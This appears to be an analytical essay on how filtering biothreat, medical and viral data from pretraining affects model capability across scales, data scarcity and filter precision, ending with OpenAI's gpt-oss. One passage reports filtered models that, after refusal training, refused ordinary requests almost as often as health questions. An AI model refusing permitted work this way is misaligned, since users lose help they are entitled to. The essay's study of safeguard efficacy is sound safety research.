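In these runs, training tokens grew in proportion to parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. A 30-fold compute penalty therefore corresponds to a model √30 ≈ 5.5 times smaller. The document-filtered model predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters would.

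For token removal, √7,000 ≈ 84, which gives an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. No model in the series is that small, so the exact multiple probably depends on extrapolating the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one. The safer conclusion is that the largest model with medical tokens removed was worse at medicine than the smallest unfiltered model.

All of the text was ordinary medicine from PubMed, a large index of biomedical papers. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Rathi and Radford also asked their models health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and used a larger language model to judge the answers. Token filtering reduced the correctness scores at least tenfold. One answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Another was fluent but wrongly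 described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease.

Roland and colleagues also found that the compute penalty on the removed subjects grew with model size. They measured a compute ratio, the fraction of its training after which the unfiltered model reached the filtered model's loss, so a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a compute penalty of 2. On the removed subjects, this ratio fell as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

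Roland and colleagues give the filtered models' ratios by size only in a chart. Their method, whose results closely tracked those of filtering, had a ratio of 0.69 on removed subjects at 200 million parameters, a penalty of about 1.45. This is far below the penalties Rathi and Radford found for medicine, but the two studies' effect sizes are not comparable. Roland and colleagues left web pages on the removed subjects in the training data, and they compared each filtered model with earlier stages of an unfiltered run of the same size. Rathi and Radford compared theirs with smaller unfiltered models that had finished training.

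The clearest figures come from the protein models. In one test, each model ranked mutations by how much they affect a protein, which is useful for designing vaccines and drugs. Maiwald and colleagues compared these rankings with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The table shows how much the correlation improved from the smallest model to the largest when the filter removed all viral proteins.

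| Proteins tested | Improvement without filtering | Improvement with filtering | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% |

The 36% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%, because it rests on only 31 sets of laboratory measurements. Even so, the filtered models clearly fell behind on viral proteins as size increased. They still improved, so a larger filtered model would be more useful to a virologist than a smaller one, but it would trail its unfiltered counterpart by a wider margin.

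Filtering out every viral protein had no statistically significant effect on predicting viral mutations in models with 150 million parameters or fewer. It lowered the correlation by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. If Maiwald and colleagues had stopped at 150 million, this test would have suggested that the filter did no measurable harm to work on viral proteins.

The unfiltered models improved faster with size than the filtered ones, as expected if larger models lose more from filtering. Similarly, filtering did the most damage on the virus families that the unfiltered model predicted best, with a correlation of about 0.5 at the larger sizes. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses accounted for roughly 77% of the total rise in loss among the families with enough test proteins. HIV is a retrovirus, so researchers working on HIV treatments would be among those most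 affected.

Most of the capability loss was also on proteins from human viruses that Maiwald and colleagues did not class as pathogens of concern. A filter meant to limit a few dangerous applications can therefore mostly reduce a model's capability in the rest of the subject.

Roland and colleagues offer a similar explanation for text, though they call it speculation. A small model improves on every subject mainly by learning how language works in general, and it can learn that from whatever text remains after filtering. As models and their training data grow, more of the improvement on a specialist subject comes from learning the subject itself, and a filtered model has less chance to do that.

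### The cost far from the filtered subject

Rathi and Radford found no drop in scores at 1.8 billion parameters on the MMLU subjects furthest from medicine, whether scientific or not. They could not use these tests to look for a trend across model sizes because their smaller models scored too poorly even without filtering. They measured loss on non-medical papers at every size, but published the results only as curves, without numbers, and the penalties they quote are all for medicine. In a single run on a test of everyday requests, the filtered models did very slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

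Document filtering also had a side effect that would not show up in the loss. Rathi and Radford gave their 1.8-billion-parameter models extra training to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The document-filtered model generalised badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. A filter can therefore make a model less useful without removing any knowledge the user wanted, although a developer could probably correct this with more training.

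Roland and colleagues conclude that the gap on retained subjects stays small up to 5 billion parameters, but their results are harder to interpret than that suggests. At 800 million parameters, their filtered models had an average compute ratio of 0.99 on the general text, a penalty of 1.01. In a separate experiment at 400 million, a model trained without any of the four specialist collections had a ratio of 0.92, a penalty of about 1.09.

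That is a surprisingly large loss from removing 1% of the training data. Roland and colleagues suggest that specialist papers also help a model predict general text, and a model that kept half of the specialist material reached 0.99. The average at 800 million may hide a similar effect, because four of the five filtered models it covers each kept one specialist collection. On a run as expensive as Grok 4's, a ratio of 0.92 would mean about $40 million of wasted compute.

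A difference in training procedure makes the trend across sizes less certain. To save memory, Roland and colleagues processed the training text in small batches and added up the adjustments from several batches before changing the parameters. Each group of batches mixed general and specialist text for the unfiltered models, but contained only one kind for the filtered models below 5 billion parameters.

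To measure this effect at 200 million parameters, they trained an unfiltered model each way. Using one kind of text per group lowered the compute ratio to 0.95 on general text and 0.76 on specialist text. Some of the apparent capability loss from filtering in the smaller models could therefore come from the training procedure.

They expect the effect to increase with model size, and they removed it at 5 billion parameters by mixing the text for every model. If the measured drop in capability looks the same at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, the real drop could still have grown slightly. They also trained only one model of each kind at those two sizes, so they have no direct measure of how much the results vary by chance.

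A slow increase in the penalty could matter a great deal at the frontier. If the penalty on general text started at 1.00 for the 50-million-parameter model and rose by one percentage point with every tenfold increase in compute, it would reach 1.04 at 5 billion parameters, a change smaller than the 5-point effect of the training procedure. At the scale of Grok 4 it would be about 1.09, which would again waste about $40 million. The study gives no evidence that the penalty grows like this, but its measurements are not precise enough to rule it out.

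The protein models provide much tighter limits. Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 at any size, while at 650 million parameters it raised the loss on viral proteins by about 0.36 to 0.44, depending on the filter and the group of viruses. Maiwald and colleagues tested 3,000 non-viral proteins and ruled out an average change in loss of more than 0.02 in either direction. The 99% figure for predicting non-viral mutations has a confidence interval from 96% to 103%.

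Maiwald and colleagues tested whether the models' internal workings could be used to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. At 3 billion parameters, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins but raised it by 0.6 points on others. The gain may have occurred because every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models trained on more non-viral protein data.

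### Where boundary knowledge falls

In the medicine experiment, biology was the subject bordering the filtered material. At 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering slightly lowered scores on MMLU's biology questions. If Rathi and Radford used the same questions as *Deep Ignorance*, the margin of error is up to 6.5 points, so the true loss could be zero or several points.

Rathi and Radford also measured loss on biology papers from bioRxiv, a site for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Both 2025 experiments lacked this kind of sensitive test. At 521 million parameters, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering for the same reduction in medical ability. A developer who filters whole documents therefore loses more knowledge of neighboring subjects than necessary, at least at that size. Rathi and Radford publish these results as curves too, and do not say whether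 the gap in biology widens or narrows as models grow.

The biology test leaves out general virology and immunology, the boundary knowledge closest to what a biothreat filter targets. Rathi and Radford counted both fields as medicine, which their filter was meant to remove. They took medical documents out of their set of biology papers, then removed medical tokens from the papers that remained.

A filter's effect on a subject depends on how much of the subject's text it removes, even if the developer hopes to keep that subject. If the filter removes nearly all the papers on some harmless branch of virology, that branch is effectively part of the filtered subject, and the experiments suggest that the capability loss there will grow with model size. If it removes only a few of them, the effect should be more like the effect on biology in the medicine experiment.

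Roland and colleagues tested an intermediate case at 400 million parameters. They trained a filtered model in which half of the specialist text carried no label, so the filter removed only the other half. The model's compute ratio on the specialist subjects was 0.85, a penalty of about 1.18. They were testing how well filtering copes with missing labels, and by that measure the result is poor, because the model learned most of what the filter was meant to keep out. The result is reassuring for boundary knowledge, though, because it suggests that a model can lose half of the text on a subject and still do fairly well on it.

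The researchers measured the penalty at only one model size, so it could rise or fall in larger models. An experiment that removed a quarter, a half and three quarters of the training text on a harmless subject, at several model sizes, would provide more evidence about boundary knowledge than any of the four studies does.

Related text can also make up for some of what the filter removes. In a smaller experiment with 26-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues removed categories of children's stories, such as those about alien encounters. The filtered models had an average ratio of 0.78 on the removed categories, a penalty of less than 1.3, presumably because the remaining stories shared many of the same words and plots. Specialist virology overlaps less with related fields than children's stories do with each other, so related text would probably make up for less of the loss.

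Filtering can do damage that is concentrated in a few words. Roland and colleagues looked at how it affected individual words in a sentence about what the herpes virus does while it lies dormant. In the model that had not seen the virology papers, the loss rose mainly on specialist terms such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on general vocabulary. They chose the sentence as an illustration, but it shows why the average loss over a whole document can look normal even when the model has become worse at predicting the terms that matter to a virologist.

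Developers who need reliable removal have good reason to lower the filter's threshold or add neighbouring subjects to it, even if this removes more borderline material than they would like. When Rathi and Radford deliberately introduced errors into their token labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. In a simpler test, Shilov and colleagues tried to keep a 64-million-parameter model from learning Spanish, and filtering likewise lost much of its effect once a few Spanish stories got through.

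The strict Wikipedia filter is an extreme version of this. To keep a model from learning biology, it also removes every article labelled as medicine or chemistry, so it weakens the model in those subjects by design. Shilov and colleagues compared both filters with a method that steers biology into a small set of parameters during training and deletes them afterwards. At that model size, their method removed more biology knowledge than either filter did for any given loss on subjects close to biology. It needed about 6% more compute to reach the same loss on general text.

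The table arranges the main results by how much of the relevant text the filters removed. Penalties for the filtered model are relative to the unfiltered one.

| Text tested | How much the filter removed | Cost | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | Nearly all medical text | Penalty of 30 (documents) or over 7,000 (tokens) at 1.8 billion | Grows |
| Viral proteins | All | Loses 64% of the improvement from scale in predicting mutations | Grows |
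| Cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | The specialist collections, but not web pages | Charted without figures | Grows |
| Four specialist subjects | Half of the specialist collections | Penalty of 1.18 at 400 million | Not tested |
| Biology outside medicine | Some, by mistake or overlap | Slight drop in scores at 1.8 billion | Charted without figures |
| General web text, code and papers | Almost none | Penalty of 1.01 at 800 million, 1.09 at 400 million | Reported as small throughout |
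| Non-viral proteins | None, or only close relatives of viral ones | Loses about 1% of the improvement from scale | None detected |

The top and bottom rows of the table support the pattern well. Capability loss grows with model size where a filter removes nearly everything, and stays small where it removes almost nothing. Only the two middle rows resemble the case of harmless virology under a biothreat filter, and each has data from only one model size.

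### What protein models can show about text

Because text and protein models show the same trend, the growing capability loss in the filtered subject is less likely to come from a peculiarity of web text or classifiers. The protein filter used recorded labels, so changes in a classifier's mistakes cannot explain the growing gap on viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues also gave every model the same amount of training data, so their trend comes from the number of parameters alone. In the two series of text models, parameters and training data grew together.

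Maiwald and colleagues conclude that their models gain little on non-viral proteins from training on viral ones, but this result is harder to apply to text. Each protein in the database is labeled with its organism, so viral proteins are easy to separate from the rest. A paper on hospital infections might cover immunology, public health and virology in the same paragraph, and a filter that removes it will damage the model's knowledge of all three. A language model may well also learn useful immunology from virology papers.

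Text models may cope better with filtering than protein models in one respect. Widely taught biology is repeated across many texts, which can help it survive a filter. The protein database has little such repetition because it groups similar sequences and keeps one representative of each group.

The widest filter also removes some animal and bacterial proteins that closely resemble viral ones. The 3,000 non-viral test proteins are a general sample, so the average could hide a large drop in performance on these proteins.

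### How far the trends would have to stretch

The models in these experiments are further from the frontier than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because training several sizes leaves less compute for the largest. The table compares the largest model in each experiment with Grok 4, which was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute figures for the medicine and Wikipedia experiments are estimates based on the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter.

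| Experiment | Largest model (parameters) | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Gap to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | about 1.3 million-fold |
| Specialist collections | 5 billion | 100 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | about 170,000-fold |
| Wikipedia biology | 254 million | 5 billion | 8 × 10¹⁸ | about 65 million-fold |
| Viral proteins | 3 billion | 315 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | about 88,000-fold |

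The comparison for proteins is only a rough guide, since an amino acid carries different information from a fragment of a word.

The series by Roland and colleagues spans about a 10,000-fold range of compute, the widest of the three. Frontier models use about 170,000 times more compute than the largest model in the series, so extending the trend to them means extrapolating over a wider range than the data cover. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified the trend at frontier scale or in models with the later training that turns them into assistants. Rathi and Radford call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters, partly because they think very large models might start to recover the filtered subject.

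These results do not rule out such a reversal. If the loss on a specialist topic peaks in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, as the formula of Smith and colleagues suggests, every model in these experiments is too small to have reached that peak. The case for absorption and the case that larger models lose more would then both predict a growing loss between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, so the growth seen there does not show which holds for a frontier model.

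## Whether removed text can be replaced when specialist data is scarce

In both 2025 experiments, the filtered models were trained on as much text as the unfiltered ones, which was possible because there was extra text available. A frontier developer may not have extra text, at least for specialist subjects. If a training run already uses every good virology paper the developer can get, there is nothing similar left to replace the papers that a filter removes.

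### How the 2025 experiments made up the difference

O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed text mostly by repeating what was left. If the 8.42% of documents that the word list removed in the main phase were of average length, the filtered model went through the remaining documents about 1.09 times to reach the same 500 billion tokens.

In the weak filter's final phase, removed documents were replaced with ones that the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. Harmless documents full of virology terms are a good source of knowledge close to the filtered topics, so this model's MMLU score, only 0.1 points below the unfiltered model's, reflects the additions as well as the removals. A developer without such documents to add might see a larger drop.

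Chen and colleagues drew their replacements from a larger pool, but they do not say how much of the additional text was about biology or chemistry.

Keeping the amount of text equal is a sensible control, because otherwise the filtered model might do worse just from training on less. But the comparison then measures the effect of filtering when other useful text replaces the removed text, which is the favourable case for filtering.

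### How much scientific text there is

According to *SciLaD* (2025), the largest public corpus of scientific text is S2ORC, a collection of open-access papers. In *SciTBERT* (2026), Gebhart and Funk estimated that S2ORC's English full text from 2000 to 2025 comes to about 74 billion tokens. They counted 1,640 billion tokens in a collection of educational web pages, although some pages appear more than once.

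Developers who want only openly licensed papers have less text available. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports 35.7 billion words of full text under such licences. Other languages would not add much, since nearly 85% of the documents in the open-science collection of *Common Corpus* (2025) are in English.

Developers can find more scientific text outside the public collections. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Darwinism*, extracted 601 billion tokens from scientific books and papers, many of them scanned, including 280 billion from papers. *SciLaD* reports no known use of the articles in Unpaywall, an index of free-to-read papers, to pretrain a language model. Frontier developers may also have bought access to journals, but they do not publish lists of their training data. It is plausible but not established that they already use nearly all the good scientific text.

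A rough calculation shows how quickly a large run could use up this supply. In *Deep Ignorance*, a collection of papers and abstracts provided 11.45 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, or 2.1%. The same share of a hypothetical 80-trillion-token frontier run would be about 1.7 trillion tokens, so the model would have to go through the available papers many times. Filtering would add to the number of passes:

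passes after filtering = passes before filtering / (1 − share removed).

The table includes a removal of 27%. If everything the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed from the final phase had been a paper, it would have removed roughly that share of the papers there.

| Source of scientific text | Tokens | Passes, nothing removed | Passes, 27% removed | Passes, half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
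| S2ORC, English full text | 74 billion | 22 | 31 | 45 |
| Papers collected by Qin and colleagues | 280 billion | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Their papers and books together | 601 billion | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5.5 |

At this scale, a developer would probably accept a lower share of scientific text instead. Either way, the shortage is likely to get worse. S2ORC grew by about 6.5 billion tokens, or roughly 10%, in the last year that Gebhart and Funk counted, while the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year.

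### Repeating and rewriting what is left

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites an earlier finding that up to about four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text. Further passes still bring meaningful gains up to about 16, and the gains end at around 40. By that standard, a developer with 601 billion tokens could lose 27% of them and the extra repetition would have little effect. A developer who relied on S2ORC would need more than 16 passes even without a filter.

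Those limits come from experiments with one scarce collection of text. They could differ in a frontier run, where scientific papers would be a small part of a mixture in which other text is plentiful.

Repeating the remaining text also restores only the number of training tokens, so the model could still lack specialist knowledge. A model trained twice on the remaining virology papers may learn them better, but it will not learn a result that appeared only in the removed papers.

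A language model could also rewrite the remaining papers. Qin and colleagues tested this on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, which had trained on 930 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics without scientific content. They then trained two versions of each model on another 600 billion tokens. One version continued with the same mixture, and the other took half of its text from scientific books and papers.

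Raw scientific text barely improved scores, even on questions written from similar books and papers. It helped only after language models had cleaned it up and rewritten many of the papers to spell out skipped steps and explain technical terms. The processed text raised scores on more than 20 tests by 2.12 points for the smaller model and 2.95 for the larger one, compared with the versions trained without scientific text. On the questions from scientific books and papers, the gains were 5.60 and 8.40 points.

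If small models learn little from raw papers, that may be another reason the 2025 experiments found so little damage from filtering. But the larger model gained more from the processed text, so it would have lost more if that text had been removed. This fits the argument that specialist text becomes more valuable as models grow, though two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

The rewriting itself would take little compute by a frontier developer's standards. The model that rewrote the papers uses 22 billion parameters per token and produced 440 billion tokens. At about two operations per parameter, that is roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.004% of the compute for Grok 4.

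However, rewriting the remaining papers cannot restore a finding that none of them contains, unless the model doing the rewriting was trained on it. A developer could use an older, unfiltered model to write new text on harmless virology. This is probably the most promising way to replace boundary knowledge, but the developer would have to filter the new text too, because it might contain some of the knowledge the filter was meant to remove.

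O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write false versions of biothreat-related papers, hoping that training on them would further reduce their filtered models' knowledge of the subject. But the models' scores on tests of that knowledge often rose. The researchers suspect that the text made the models better at guessing the answers to multiple-choice questions without teaching them any real biology. A developer who added synthetic virology text might see a similar rise in test scores and wrongly conclude that the lost knowledge had returned.

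### What quality filters suggest about running out of text

Mohri and colleagues studied scarcity more generally, asking whether filtering web text for quality still helps when developers have plenty of compute but little text. Developers routinely filter this way, and it helps when they have more text than their compute allows them to train on.

One study compared five quality filters with no filter, using models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. Three filters each applied a single rule: keeping only English left 28.2% of the text, removing repetitive pages left 45.3%, and requiring at least two common English words left 50.4%. The other two combined several rules and left 13% and 2.1%. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered pool of about 670 million tokens.

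Large models could even benefit from text that looks worthless. Adding web pages with their words in random order made the smallest model worse, but with enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these additions than without them, presumably because it could still learn which words tend to appear together.

With larger pools, models needed more passes over the unfiltered text before it gave an advantage. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the full 670-million-token pool to outperform one trained on text from the filter that kept 13%. It needed about three passes for a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten for a pool of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, containing the text of a public web archive up to 2023, and projected that using no filter could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP.

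That is 2,000 times the estimated compute for Grok 4. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, frontier runs would take almost five years to grow that much. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which would be a tenth of the compute required. The projection extends the trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any they tested, so it could easily be off by a factor of ten.

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed between 1% and 9% of the text, while the quality filters removed between half and 98%, so the projection doesn't show when biothreat filtering would reduce capability too much. Removing 8% of 240 trillion tokens would leave about 221 trillion, far more than the 80 trillion in the hypothetical frontier run. For general web text, a developer could replace everything the filter removed, as Chen and colleagues did, though the replacement pages might be of lower quality.

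A quality filter removes pages that seem unlikely to teach the model much, which can help small models because more of their training goes to better text. But a biothreat filter removes some well-written, accurate papers because of their subject. There is no reason to expect this to improve harmless abilities at any model size, so small models gain no benefit that could disappear at larger scale.

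Removing text probably still matters more once a developer has no new text to replace it with. Developers may be years from that point for the web as a whole, but they may have already reached it for scientific papers, since a frontier training run could go through all of S2ORC many times.

Mohri and colleagues left out synthetic data, which they expect could delay the point at which unfiltered text outperforms filtered text. If low-quality text helps mainly by keeping models from memorising the rest of the training data, synthetic data might be strictly better than that text.

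### How precision determines the loss

How much text a developer has to replace depends on the filter's precision, the share of removed documents that are actually hazardous:

precision = (share of hazardous documents caught × hazardous share of corpus) / share of corpus removed.

In a hypothetical corpus of equal-length documents, 0.1% are hazardous, a figure chosen for illustration and not measured. One filter removes 8% of the corpus and another removes 0.2%, and both catch 98% of the hazardous documents.

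| | Filter removing 8% | Filter removing 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed, as a share of the corpus | 0.098% | 0.098% |
| Harmless documents removed, as a share of the corpus | 7.9% | 0.102% |
| Precision | 1.2% | 49% |
| Harmless text lost from 80 trillion tokens | 6.3 trillion | 82 billion |

Both filters give the same protection, but the first removes 77 times as much harmless text.

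The result depends heavily on the assumption that 0.1% of documents are hazardous. If 1% were hazardous, the first filter's precision would be about 12%, and the second filter could catch at most a fifth of the hazardous documents, because it removes only 0.2% of the corpus.

A filter's precision on a test set can be much higher than its precision on the real corpus. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 44% on a test set in which 36% of the documents belonged to the forget domain. If only 0.1% of the real corpus belonged to that domain, the list's precision there would be about 1%. Even the lightest filter in the study, which removed 0.94% of the main corpus, would then have a precision of at most 11%.

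Which harmless documents a filter removes also matters. In the example, the more precise filter wrongly removes 82 billion tokens, slightly more than all the English full text in S2ORC. If those tokens were spread evenly over the corpus, a model would lose about one scientific paper in a thousand, and there would be little to replace. If they all came from scientific papers, the filter could remove the entire S2ORC collection.

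Real filters fall somewhere in between, but those in *Deep Ignorance* mostly removed scientific papers from the final phase of training. A developer should therefore measure how many harmless documents the filter removes within virology, immunology and similar subjects, because the error rate there could be high even if it is low over the whole corpus.

### What a better classifier would cost

A more accurate classifier usually has more parameters, so it takes more compute to run. The total cost of scanning grows in proportion to the corpus, but so does the cost of training on it. Running a classifier takes about two operations per parameter for each token, while training takes about six, so

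scanning compute / training compute ≈ (classifier parameters × share of text scanned) / (3 × model parameters).

The size of the corpus cancels out, so scanning's share of compute depends on how large the classifier is compared with the model. That share is even smaller if the model trains on the text more than once, because the classifier reads each document only once.

Scanning the whole corpus with an 8-billion-parameter classifier would take about 0.3% as much compute as training a trillion-parameter model. A 70-billion-parameter classifier would take 2.3%, or about $11 million on a $490 million run. If a word list first ruled out 92% of the text, the classifier would only have to scan the rest, for about $1 million. These percentages would be ten times higher for a model that used only 100 billion parameters per token.

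A $1 million scan would pay for itself if it reduced the compute penalty on useful text by 0.2 percentage points. A classifier that is too expensive for a medium-sized model, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was for Chen and colleagues, can be affordable for a frontier run. Developers can also reuse the results for their next model and scan only the new documents.

Compute may not be the main obstacle, however. Chen and colleagues found that filtering stopped working when they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check. They suggest that harm is hard to define in written instructions, and that a classifier may learn it better from labelled examples. But expert labels are expensive. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover cybersecurity and chemistry as well as biology.

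Experts would also have to check the results. Measuring precision is fairly easy, because they can read a few hundred of the removed documents and count the harmless ones. Estimating how many hazardous documents the filter missed is much harder. In the example above, 0.1% of documents are hazardous and the filter would miss 2% of those, so experts would find only about two in every 100,000 remaining documents they read.

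## What gpt-oss shows and cannot show

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two language models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of their pretraining data. The larger model took roughly 130 times as much compute to train as a model in *Deep Ignorance*, and it did well on science and health tests. This might mean that filtering does little harm to capabilities at that scale, or that the filter removed little of the material that the tests cover. Scores for an unfiltered version would help settle this, but OpenAI's reports on the two models do not include any.

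### Design and training compute

Both models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters, called the active parameters, process each token. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b contains 128 blocks of parameters called experts, and a small component called a router picks four of them for each token. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts.

The parameter counts and training times in the table come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). An H100-hour is one hour of computing on one Nvidia H100, the chip OpenAI used. The compute figures are estimates.

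| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Active parameters | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Training time | 2.1 million H100-hours | a little over 210,000 H100-hours |
| Estimated training compute | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Multiple of one *Deep Ignorance* run | about 130 | about 13 |

The larger model has 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, but it uses fewer per token (5.1 billion, compared with 6.9 billion).

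OpenAI describes the training text only as "trillions of tokens", so the compute estimate has to come from the training time. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision most developers train with. If OpenAI kept its chips at 40% of that speed, the larger model took

(2.1 × 10⁶ hours) × (3,600 seconds) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the chips ran at 20% of their top speed, the compute estimate would be half as large. If OpenAI trained at a lower precision, which doubles an H100's top speed, the estimate would be twice as large. Across this range, gpt-oss-120b used 65 to 260 times as much compute as one *Deep Ignorance* run, and Grok 4 used 80 to 330 times as much as gpt-oss-120b. On a logarithmic scale, gpt-oss-120b is about halfway between the *Deep Ignorance* models and the frontier.

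The true figure may be lower than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That much compute could train a model with 5.1 billion active parameters on about 100 trillion tokens, which is a lot for a dataset that OpenAI describes as "trillions" of tokens. If the model trained on 20 trillion tokens, it used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 27 times the compute of a *Deep Ignorance* run. In that case, the chips spent most of their time idle or on other work.

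### What OpenAI filtered

The model card mentions the filtering only briefly. OpenAI removed harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the filters from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Those filters target material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of the risks of gpt-oss, also reports that the company downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. It concludes that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of openly available models but would not substantially advance them.

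Downsampling reduces how much biology text a model trains on, whether or not a given document is hazardous. Its effect depends on how many times the model would otherwise have trained on each document, which Wallace and colleagues do not report. If OpenAI cut four passes over a collection of papers to two, every paper would still be there, and the model would probably lose very little. If it cut one pass to half a pass, half of the papers would be missing, along with any facts that only they contained.

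OpenAI also leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the filter:

- how the filter recognises hazardous text, and where OpenAI set its threshold
- how many documents it removed, and how many of those were harmless
- which biology datasets OpenAI downsampled
- whether OpenAI added other biology text to make up for the losses

The description in the gpt-oss model card fits both a filter that removed a few thousand documents and one that removed most virology text, but the second would reduce the model's capabilities much more.

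OpenAI gives even less detail about the pretraining data of some of its other models. The GPT-5 system card describes "rigorous filtering" to maintain data quality and reduce risks. It mentions reducing personal information and using safety classifiers to help keep out harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. The description does not single out biology, so it does not show whether OpenAI used the CBRN filters again. Wei's account of filtering at Anthropic was more specific about the results but gave no figures.

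### General science and health

OpenAI compared the gpt-oss models with three of its closed models, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini. All five are reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The scores in the table are percentages, and the gpt-oss models were run at their highest reasoning setting.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o3-mini | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
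| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 80.1 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| HealthBench | 42.5 | 57.6 | 37.8 | 50.1 | 59.8 |
| HealthBench Hard | 10.8 | 30.0 | 4.0 | 17.5 | 31.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 82.6 | 90.0 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.8 |

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. The larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.3 points below o4-mini, but about nine tenths of the questions are on physics and chemistry. If filtering had made the model miss an additional quarter of the biology questions, its total would have dropped by about 2.5 points. That is well within the margin of error, which is nearly 8 points for the difference between two independent scores on a test of this size.

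gpt-oss scores 3 points below o4-mini on MMLU, a gap too large to be due to the choice of questions. The gap is about 420 questions, nearly as many as MMLU has in high-school and college biology combined, so most of it must come from other subjects. A general lack of knowledge explains it better than a biology filter does.

HealthBench tests how well a model handles realistic health conversations with patients and professionals. On this test, gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini by 7.5 points and came close to o3, so the filter seems unlikely to have badly damaged its everyday medical knowledge. However, it scored below all three closed models on HealthBench Consensus, a subset that several physicians had validated. Widely repeated knowledge, such as everyday medicine, should also survive a biothreat filter most easily.

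### Virology and laboratory work

OpenAI also ran tests closer to the filtered subject, most of which involve diagnosing why a laboratory experiment went wrong. The margin in the last column is the smallest difference between two models' scores that would be statistically significant, assuming the scores are independent and each model answered every question once.

| Test | Questions | Human scores for comparison | Models' results | Margin |
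|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | Average 40% | All above | 7 points |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | All below both | 13 points |
| Tacit knowledge | Not stated | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | All between the two | Unknown |
| TroubleshootingBench | 52 or 156 | 80th-percentile expert 36.4% | All below | 10 to 18 points |

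ProtocolQA uses published laboratory protocols with errors added. The tacit knowledge test covers know-how that people in a field rarely write down. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves. These protocols are not available online, and each has three questions. Wallace and colleagues used only one question per protocol.

OpenAI's o3 scored highest on all four tests. The released gpt-oss-120b also did well against the open models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. When Wallace and colleagues tested it without web browsing, at least one of those models matched or nearly matched it on most of their biology tests. It did significantly better than all three on TroubleshootingBench. According to the commentary *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, DeepSeek R1 has 37 billion active parameters, about seven times as many as gpt-oss-120b.

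The margins of error are wide enough that a loss a virologist would notice could go undetected. On ProtocolQA, for example, filtering could have lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by 10 points without a statistically significant difference from an otherwise identical unfiltered model. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would narrow the margins, as it would for *Deep Ignorance*.

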